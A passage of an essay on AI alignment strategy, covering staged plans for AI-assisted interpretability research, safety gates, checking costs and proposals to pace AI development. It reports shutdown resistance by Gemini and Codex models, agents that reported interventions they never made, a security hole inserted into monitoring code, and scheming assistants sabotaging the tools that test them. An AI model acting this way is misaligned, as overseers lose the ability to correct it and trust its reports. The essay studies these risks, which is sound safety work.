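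The first stage of Carlsmith's plan doesn't have to wait for interpretability, because experiments and mathematical checks show whether the work is good. Interpretability matters more in the second stage, as one of several ways to learn whether a system that behaved well on checkable work will also behave well on work that can't be checked this way. Carlsmith thinks careful study of behaviour could be extremely informative at that stage even without much insight into a model's internals, provided the model isn't scheming. A scheming model could manipulate the results, so developers would first have to rule scheming out. If they couldn't, he would look for a different plan before trying to get research from such a model, and if he did use one, he would trust only work that developers could check very thoroughly.

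He sets no threshold for moving from one stage to the next. People could still supervise in the second stage by letting the research run and intervening only when they found a problem. He leaves open how large a role they should keep, since more supervision may make a developer less competitive.

The plan is strongest where it relies on experiments, but Carlsmith identifies a weakness there too. Physics and biology have a good record of catching honest mistakes, but they have rarely faced researchers who were trying to make the field fail. Their record is therefore little evidence of how well the same checks would catch a saboteur.

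### Google DeepMind's four safety arguments

Google DeepMind's approach centres on AI-assisted oversight, which it calls amplified oversight. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) propose using it to train models, then adding monitoring and access controls in case the training fails. They treat interpretability as an "enabler" that could strengthen all these measures, but in April 2025 they called it "still quite nascent". They would automate alignment research where feasible to speed it up, but automation is not their main goal.

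The approach assumes that AI capabilities won't jump suddenly when compute and research effort grow gradually. If so, developers can test each safeguard on models only slightly less capable than the ones they will need it for. However, the assumption doesn't limit how fast progress is in calendar time. If AI speeds up AI research, several stages could go by in a few months, and Shah and colleagues expect that AI might then have to do more of the safety work.

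They describe four arguments that a developer could make for a model's safety, which can serve as gates:

- **Inability:** the model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. Tests of its capabilities supply the evidence.
- **Supervision:** developers would notice harmful actions and stop them. To test this, a red team trains or prompts a model to attempt a harmless stand-in for the harm while the safeguards are running.
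- **Incentives:** training rewarded the intended goal, so the model should be pursuing it. It is hard to show that training covered every situation the model might meet.
- **Understanding:** people have analysed the finished model well enough to certify that its outputs are safe without trying every input.

In 2025 Shah and colleagues thought the inability argument, that an AI isn't capable of causing severe harm, might soon stop applying. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make the argument harder to use for cybersecurity, although none came close to what Shah and colleagues mean by severe harm, which is harm to humanity as a whole. A developer that can no longer use this argument has to rely on supervision, which fails if the AI monitors are also misaligned and withhold what they see.

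Only the understanding argument requires mature interpretability, and Shah and colleagues said they were far from being able to make that argument. They would use weaker tools much sooner. A tool that is often wrong can still help researchers work out why a model failed, help a red team decide where to look, or serve as a first monitor that takes little compute. Deciding whether to release a model requires much more confidence.

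The company would make these arguments itself. Shah and colleagues say society should decide which harms count as severe. In their plan for preventing misuse, they also recommend keeping the red team separate from the staff who build the safeguards, or bringing in outside partners, so that the testers don't overlook the same things as the builders. The same precaution would make sense for misalignment.

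Eight months later, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained how it now judges its progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends testing each idea on a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that stands in for the real goal. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations, but later found that this told it little about whether they were useful. It learned much more by trying them on practical tasks. When researchers explore without a task in mind, the team aims to find out within about two weeks whether the idea is working.

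Proxy tasks can also mislead. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It could get an excellent score and still miss every strategic lie.

*How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, a companion essay from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, considers interpretability good at producing insights but weak at being complete or precise. The team therefore prefers to investigate particular incidents, such as a model putting a security hole in monitoring code, and establish whether the model was scheming or confused. It no longer aims to prove that a whole model is aligned. In a staged plan, evidence of scheming from such tools is a reason to stop, but finding none doesn't justify moving to the next stage, because the tools may have missed it. Developers would need some other kind of evidence to proceed, and the understanding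 argument has lost one of its most likely sources of support.

Some critics think the team gave up too much. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that the most important discoveries are nearly impossible to justify in advance by their uses, citing Newton and Darwin as examples. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when researchers have to beat simpler methods on a task, the work that survives is whatever performs best, whether or not it explains anything. This problem matters little on the lower rungs, where a useful monitor is enough, but much more for certifying a successor, where the practical tools are least adequate.

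### Estimating failures too rare to see

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on alignment theory, is pursuing the demanding kind of understanding that Google DeepMind's team has set aside. It wants to calculate how often a model would fail catastrophically, even if nobody has seen it do so.

Ordinary testing can't reliably measure rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have about a 99% chance of finding nothing. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a way around this problem. Suppose that a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Developers would need about 10¹⁸ random tests to see all three occur together. If they know how the model works, they can estimate each condition's probability separately with about three million samples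 and multiply the results.

The shortcut works only if the conditions are independent. If all three always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, therefore wants to break a model into simple pieces that also "can't conspire". Analysing one neuron at a time wouldn't be enough, because deception could come from how harmless-looking neurons interact.

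Winer's plan has four steps:

1. Monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it.
2. Use that structure to improve an estimator, which calculates the model's behaviour from its weights instead of from samples of its outputs.
3. Estimate the probability of catastrophic failure on the inputs the model will actually receive.
4. Train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

The last step trains the model on the test, which Amodei warned against. Winer's answer is to build an estimator so robust that a model can't lower its score without becoming safer. Shah and colleagues also thought developers could train against an interpretability measure if it held up under that training, which they considered more likely for tools that give high confidence. If ARC succeeded, developers would no longer need to keep the test out of training, but the model would probably learn to exploit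 any weakness in the estimator.

Every step in this plan depends on first understanding the model, and the evidence for proceeding is a single number. Developers would also need a mathematically precise definition of good behaviour. Whoever wrote that definition and chose the acceptable failure rate would in effect decide when a model was safe enough to use.

ARC is a long way from applying this to a large model. One of its best results so far is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network more efficiently than sampling does, but that network has random weights and random inputs, unlike a language model, which has trained weights and real-world inputs. Beating random sampling is also a low bar for very rare events. As *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out, guessing zero is already extremely accurate in absolute terms. For the catastrophe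 with three conditions, that guess is useless even though it is wrong by only one part in 10¹⁸.

AI assistance may suit this work better than most interpretability research, because people can check an estimator against ordinary sampling wherever failures are common enough to be counted. ARC's researchers already use AI extensively, and the organisation is hiring someone to automate as much of its work as possible. But in *Returning to ARC*, its executive director, Paul Christiano, warns that AI systems' conceptual research may remain "slop" that performs well only in the short term. If so, people would have to do the second stage of Carlsmith's plan themselves, when they had little attention to spare.

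Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He still thinks the attempt is worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he expects their failures to be correlated. He regards ARC's programme as a backup and isn't asking developers to stop using AI to do research until it succeeds. Few developers would agree to stop, given the programme's low chance of success.

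### How an error could travel round the loop

The main objection to any such loop is that a misaligned assistant could weaken the tool, the weakened tool could then fail to detect misalignment in the next assistant, and so on. How serious this is depends on what else the assistant does.

Suppose that one new assistant in ten is misaligned, that every aligned one passes the examination, and that a sound tool misses 20% of the misaligned ones. About 2% of the assistants that pass are then misaligned. If one of them secretly alters the tool to miss every misaligned assistant, the next assistant has a 10% chance of being misaligned, the same as with no tool. But that assistant is probably aligned, and if aligned assistants repair the tool, the damage does not last. Over many rounds, only about 2.4% of the assistants in use would be misaligned.

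Now suppose that a misaligned assistant also helps train its successor and always passes on its aims. A single failure then makes every later assistant misaligned. If the first assistant is aligned, the chance that the current one is misaligned rises to about 20% after ten rounds. Developers should therefore avoid letting one AI system both build the test and train the model that has to pass it. Giving the two jobs to different systems would help, but if those systems make the same mistakes, it would help less than it appears to.

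Outside checks help even more. If people had a 50% chance in each round of discovering a misaligned assistant and replacing it with an aligned one, the figure after ten rounds would be about 4% instead of 20%. To do this, they need evidence that the assistant couldn't have influenced. Researchers have proposed three possible sources of such evidence.

The most direct way to check whether an AI assistant has sabotaged an interpretability tool is for people to test the tool on new models in which they have planted flaws, because the assistant can't rig a test it has never seen. But planted flaws may not resemble real ones, and people may be unable to invent the kinds of flaws a much more capable model would have. These tests can show that an assistant has ruined a tool, but they are much weaker evidence that the tool is good enough.

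A correct explanation of a model's behaviour should predict the effect of an intervention, such as a change to the prompt. Google DeepMind's team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. From its written reasoning, the researchers guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They predicted that a clearer prompt would solve the problem, and with that prompt it always complied. An AI assistant would find it hard to fake such a result if people ran the experiment themselves. They should do so, because some interpretability agents have reported interventions they never made.

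A confirmed prediction supports one explanation of one behaviour, but it can't show that nothing else is wrong. It also may not hold for other models. Palisade, a research organisation, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

**Readers built from other models.** Google DeepMind's team is also enthusiastic about training models to describe another model's activations in words, as natural language autoencoders do. A reader built from an older model that people already trust would be less likely to share a new assistant's hidden aims than a reader that started as a copy of the assistant. But the older model might lack the concepts to describe what it was reading. Such readers also make false statements, and *The pragmatic interpretability trap* points out that people can't trace which part of an activation led to a description.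 This is the weakest of the anchors because people need the other two to check whether a reader's descriptions are true.

Together, the anchors are a strong reason to use the loop on the lower rungs, where people can make realistic tests and repeat the important experiments. They become less useful as assistants become more capable, because people will find it harder to invent good tests and think of the right predictions. Christiano describes how people could eventually be unable to tell whether their AI assistants have found a real threat or are raising a false alarm.

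### Whether the gates would hold

A gate between stages offers no protection if the developer relaxes it when a model fails. Anthropic has dropped its unilateral commitments to pause and withdrawn a goal for alignment assessments that had a deadline. Commercial pressure may not have caused either change, but both show how easily a company can revise a gate it controls.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team denies a related suspicion, that it turned to practical work to prove itself useful to Google. It says it has a lot of autonomy, and points out that researchers outside AI companies have argued for much the same approach. That is a reasonable defence of the team's choice of research, but a decision to release a model would come under far greater pressure, and the interpretability team might not be the one making it.

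Competition also limits how long a gate can stay closed. Shah and colleagues designed their approach so that a developer could apply it at short notice, because powerful AI might arrive by 2030. This is sensible when nobody knows the arrival date, but it means developers could have to rely on whichever safeguards are ready by then. Shah and colleagues also warn that one developer's restraint may achieve little if a less careful rival races ahead. Carlsmith thinks developers will need to hold capabilities back to make time for alignment research, even after automating that research, but doubts that they would do so for very long. Christiano thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of severe risk.

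If they are right, a gate that can only stop an assistant's work will probably be overridden the first time it matters. A gate that reduces reliance on the assistant by one level would disrupt a developer's work much less, so it is more likely to last. For example, a model that failed its examination could keep running experiments while people resumed grading them.

Gates should also be specific enough for outsiders to notice when a developer changes them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for research to quantify how reliable oversight is when less capable systems supervise more capable ones. With such measurements, a developer could publish a pass mark before testing a model. Almost any result would satisfy Anthropic's retired goal that interpretability should add "meaningful signal". It would be much harder to reinterpret a rule that, in models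 built by outsiders, an interpretability tool must catch at least half of the planted flaws that behavioural tests missed.

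## How to divide time and compute between them

A published pass mark does little good if no tool can meet it when developers want to hand over the next kind of task to AI. Whether a tool is ready by then depends on what developers worked on beforehand and how much of that work they left to AI systems.

### Work to do now and work to leave

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord compared the value of researching a distant risk now and later. His main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. People see distant problems unclearly, so they may work on the wrong part or spend years on something later tools would have made easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early would have less than a tenth of the value it would have later. The 2024 work on sparse autoencoders by Google DeepMind's interpretability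 team arguably lost value for this reason.

But that team also learned that it should change direction, and Ord thought such discoveries are worth more the earlier they come. The same goes for training people and bringing more of them into a field. Starting early also helps when research has stages that must be done in order. Ord was least certain about this effect, because examples from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years might be enough. But he was thinking about risks decades away, and if developers have only a couple of years left, they may already need that head start.

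Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, gives serial work much more weight in *A note about differential technological development*. In his toy example, aligning an AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Enough people working in parallel could do 900 of them in five-year chunks. The other 100 are four chunks that each take 25 years, however many people help. If powerful AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work.

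Interpretability seems to include both parallel and serial work. Soares's clearest example of parallel work is a large number of people using transparency tools to study an artificial mind, and his clearest example of serial work is developing the right concepts for thinking about minds. A commenter replied that parts of interpretability are serial too, such as finding the best way to interpret transformers, the networks behind today's language models. The field's history supports the commenter. Researchers have moved from studying single neurons to using sparse autoencoders and then tools that describe activations in words, and they learned a lot about what each new method needed from the failures of the previous one.

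AI systems will probably soon do much of the parallel work cheaply, which is a reason to leave it until later. The agents that Chen and colleagues used already cost far less per hour than human researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20% of the papers in one benchmark in 2024, and had saturated it fifteen months later. A developer that pays people to label features or rerun published experiments today is probably overpaying. But it can't leave everything until later, because people have to build the test models that agents must not see, and they need practice judging interpretability research before there is far more of it to judge.

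Soares would object to advancing AI capabilities just to get AI labour sooner, because doing so uses up time that the serial work needs. That objection doesn't apply to using models that already exist.

Nobody knows how much time is left, which strengthens the case for working early. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) assumes that the chance of solving a problem of very uncertain difficulty rises with the logarithm of the work put in. An extra unit of work is then worth about 1/*x*, where *x* is the total work done before the solution is needed. Suppose interpretability will receive 10 units of work if the deadline comes early and 80 if it comes late. An extra unit today is worth eight times as much in the early case, so planning for an early deadline makes sense even if it is only a fifth as likely as a late one.

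Cotton-Barratt used estimates from his colleagues at Oxford and found that extra work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years was about three times as valuable as work aimed at later AI. In a second model, where today's work attracts more people to the field, work aimed at later AI was about 50% more valuable. He thought the truth was somewhere in between.

### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, a developer will begin to rely heavily on AI researchers in month 24, but making interpretability good enough for that will take 30 months at today's pace. If AI doesn't help until interpretability is ready, interpretability will be six months late.

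Suppose the developer starts using AI help in month 12 instead. It then has 18 months of work left and 12 months to do it in, so the work has to go 1.5 times as fast. If AI systems do a share *p* of the work at ten times human speed, and people do the rest at the usual speed, each month's worth of work takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/10 months. This gives:

Pace = 1 / (1 − 0.9*p*)

To reach a pace of 1.5, the developer has to automate about 37% of the work. At 60%, interpretability is ready in month 20.3, well before the deadline, and at 25% it is ready near month 26, about two months late.

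Faster AI systems would barely help in that last case. Even if they did their 25% instantly, people would need 13.5 months for the rest and would finish halfway through month 26. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the part of a process nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the related point that adding researchers to any field speeds up progress only as far as they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

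The share of work that must be automated also depends on when AI help begins. A developer that used it from the beginning would have to automate 22% of the work, while one that waited until month 18 would have to automate 56%. In practice, the automated share would grow gradually. If it rose steadily from zero in month 12 to 60% in month 24, the developer would have done 17.3 of the remaining 18 months of work by the deadline and would finish about ten days late.

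### What checking costs

So far the example assumes that nobody spends time checking the AI systems' work. Let *c* be the time people spend on checking, as a fraction of the time the work would have taken them to do themselves. The formula becomes:

Pace = 1 / (1 − (0.9 − *c*)*p*)

The table shows the month in which interpretability would be ready.

| Share of work automated | No checking | Checking takes 20% of the original time | Checking takes 50% |
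|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 26.9 | 28.2 |
| 37% | 24.0 | 25.3 | 27.3 |
| 60% | 20.3 | 22.4 | 25.7 |
| 90% | 15.4 | 18.7 | 23.5 |

If checking takes 20% of the original time, the developer has to automate 48% of the work to meet the deadline, and at 50% it has to automate 83%. Above about 57%, the developer misses the deadline even if it automates everything.

This affects how to divide money between the two methods. Suppose AI does 60% of the work and checking takes 50% of the original time. Raising the automated share to 90% would save about two months, while better oversight tools that cut checking to 20% would save more than three. A developer that wants interpretability soon may therefore gain most by spending its next dollar on oversight, provided that the faster checks catch as many errors as the slow ones did. They may not, since help from an AI barely improved people's judgments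 in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, and that the company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

A developer can always remove the bottleneck by checking less, but people may then see only a small share of the work. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 AI agent transcripts a week for closer inspection, and about 50 of those reach a person, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. That may be enough to catch the most blatant misconduct, but a subtle mistake in an interpretability experiment probably wouldn't be among the 50.

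### What developers have published

The worked example depends on how much research AI does and how much compute goes to safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives figures for both.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and none of it was fully autonomous. To make the estimate, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. The grades come from Anthropic's own models, so they could share a bias.

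The 26% is the company's average, and *p* for interpretability could be well above or below it. The figure also doesn't measure speed, or the time that people spend supervising the work Claude leads. If AI did 26% of interpretability work at ten times human speed and nobody checked it, interpretability would be ready almost two months late.

Anthropic also measured how much of its compute went to AI research and development and how much to safety research during one week in July. Its stated reason, quoted in Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, is that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and could help to enforce a slowdown. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs far less compute than training frontier models, so safety's share of compute doesn't show how much effort goes into it overall.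 If skilled people are the scarcer resource, more compute for safety may help less than a larger team would.

There appears to be no public breakdown of how any leading developer divides its spending, staff or compute between interpretability and AI-assisted oversight. OpenAI's 20% compute pledge covered superintelligence alignment as a whole. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a developer is neglecting one of the two, and developers can't easily compare their own choices with their rivals'. A company could easily fix this by publishing headcounts for each area, which would reveal much less to competitors than details of how it uses compute.

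### AI help also brings the deadline closer

Another weakness of the worked example is that it keeps the deadline fixed at month 24 while AI speeds up interpretability, even though AI also speeds up the research that makes models more capable.

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI development comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found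 most informative, so the public can't check the strongest evidence.

Suppose AI help doubles the pace of both capabilities and interpretability research from month 12. The remaining 12 months of capabilities work then take six, so heavy reliance begins in month 18, but interpretability isn't ready until month 21. To be ready by month 18, interpretability research would have to go three times as fast as today, which means automating 74% of the work without any checking. In general, AI has to speed up interpretability at least 1.5 times as much as it speeds up capabilities for the developer to meet the deadline.

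Without a deliberate effort, AI agents seem more likely to speed up capabilities research than interpretability. They do best when they can measure their progress, which is easier in capabilities research than in the search for hidden aims. But the developer decides where its agents work. If it assigned them to interpretability and left capabilities research at its present pace, automating 37% would again be enough. A company would give up more this way than by adding any likely sum to its interpretability budget, because it would lose faster progress on the product it sells.

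### Paying for more time

A developer can also put resources into delaying heavy reliance on AI. In the original example, a three-month delay would cut the share of work that AI had to do from 37% to 19%, and with a six-month delay even the strict order would work. Delay helps only if the developer has something useful to do with the extra time and nobody else uses it to overtake them.

In April 2025, Amodei proposed that the United States and other democracies use part of any lead over China to put interpretability on a more solid footing before building truly powerful AI. He thought well-enforced export controls on chips could give them a lead of one or two years. He believed using it this way could decide whether his "MRI for AI" worked in time.

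His own forecasts make that look optimistic, because they leave at least three years between the possible arrival of powerful AI and reliable interpretability. A two-year lead would close that gap only if interpretability also sped up. The plan also requires having a lead, since Amodei expected that if the United States and China reached powerful AI simultaneously, geopolitical pressure would make any slowdown essentially impossible. And one company couldn't use a national lead to slow down on its own, because its American rivals could carry on.

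*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asks the AI industry to slow down. It gives two reasons: AI has been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer of 2026, and a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, then adds coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination between governments worldwide. Anthropic could commit to only the first step on its own.

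He doesn't think slowing down would have made sense in 2023. Models then were too weak to reveal much about alignment problems, and studying them would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Current models are much more informative, so an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Ord's point about nearsightedness. It also answers the worry that slowing down would postpone the AI help interpretability needs, because developers lose less by waiting for better models if existing ones can already do much of the work.

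Who should set the pace is a harder question. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow and is preparing to go public, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. His argument is a good reason to be wary of a voluntary agreement, though a slowdown could be right even if it suited Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moves somewhat closer to Karpf's position by proposing legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

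Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Their argument holds only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American progress, and they describe their proposals as tentative.

Slowing down might also achieve too little. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of compute that companies use for capabilities research and having independent auditors verify it. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration of AI progress) by a year. They think this delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put a more durable policy in place.

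Their illustration also shows that most of the compute a cap frees need not go to safety. Capabilities research falls from 64% of an example company's compute to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. All other research rises only from 4% to 11%. The company gets more time, but interpretability and oversight get only a small part of the compute taken from capabilities research.

Extra compute for safety research can come from customers instead of capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can draw on both. When the company takes heavily from customers at the start, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% under pessimistic assumptions and from 25% to 14% under optimistic ones. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research improved on this by no more than one percentage point. But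 the model assumes that compute produces safety knowledge. If the bottleneck is people who can check the results, adding compute helps less, and delay becomes relatively more valuable.

In November 2026 Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. They would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone. This would partly put the interpretability-first argument into practice, although developers could presumably meet such a milestone with other kinds of monitoring too. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's own loss figures. He also noted that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning,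 the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit based only on loss while its models became much better at research.

### Short and long timelines

How a developer should divide its effort depends mostly on when it will begin to rely heavily on AI-assisted alignment research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. A trend that began near zero in February 2026 is a weak basis for a forecast, but a developer can't dismiss the possibility.

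If heavy reliance begins in month 12 of the worked example, the developer has to do 30 months of work in 12. It would need to automate two-thirds of the work from the first day and check none of it, which would defeat the purpose. A developer in this position should give up on general understanding for now. It should put most of its interpretability effort into monitors and tools for particular problems, and spend more on oversight, because people will have to check a lot of AI work whatever happens to interpretability. Delaying heavy reliance would also help most in this case, because three extra months would add a quarter to the time available.

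If heavy reliance is four years away, interpretability is ready 18 months early even under the strict order. The developer then has time for serial work that may take years to produce results, such as ARC's theory or the search for better basic methods, and time to train more people to do it. The developer should postpone most labelling and replication until agents can do them more cheaply. Oversight needs less money at first, because there is less AI work to check, and more as agents take over the parallel tasks.

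Most developers can't tell which of these situations they are in. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that people should take this uncertainty seriously and that the field needs a portfolio of work. Cotton-Barratt's reasoning would put more of that portfolio into work for the short timeline, because only today's researchers can help if the deadline is early, while people who start later can still help if it is late. A large developer could follow both by assigning most of its interpretability staff to tools it could use within a year and letting a smaller group work without that deadline.

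New models with planted flaws are worth building on either timeline, because developers can use them to test both interpretability tools and AI overseers. Models built today will become less realistic as AI systems improve, so developers should set aside time and compute to build new ones regularly instead of building one large collection now.
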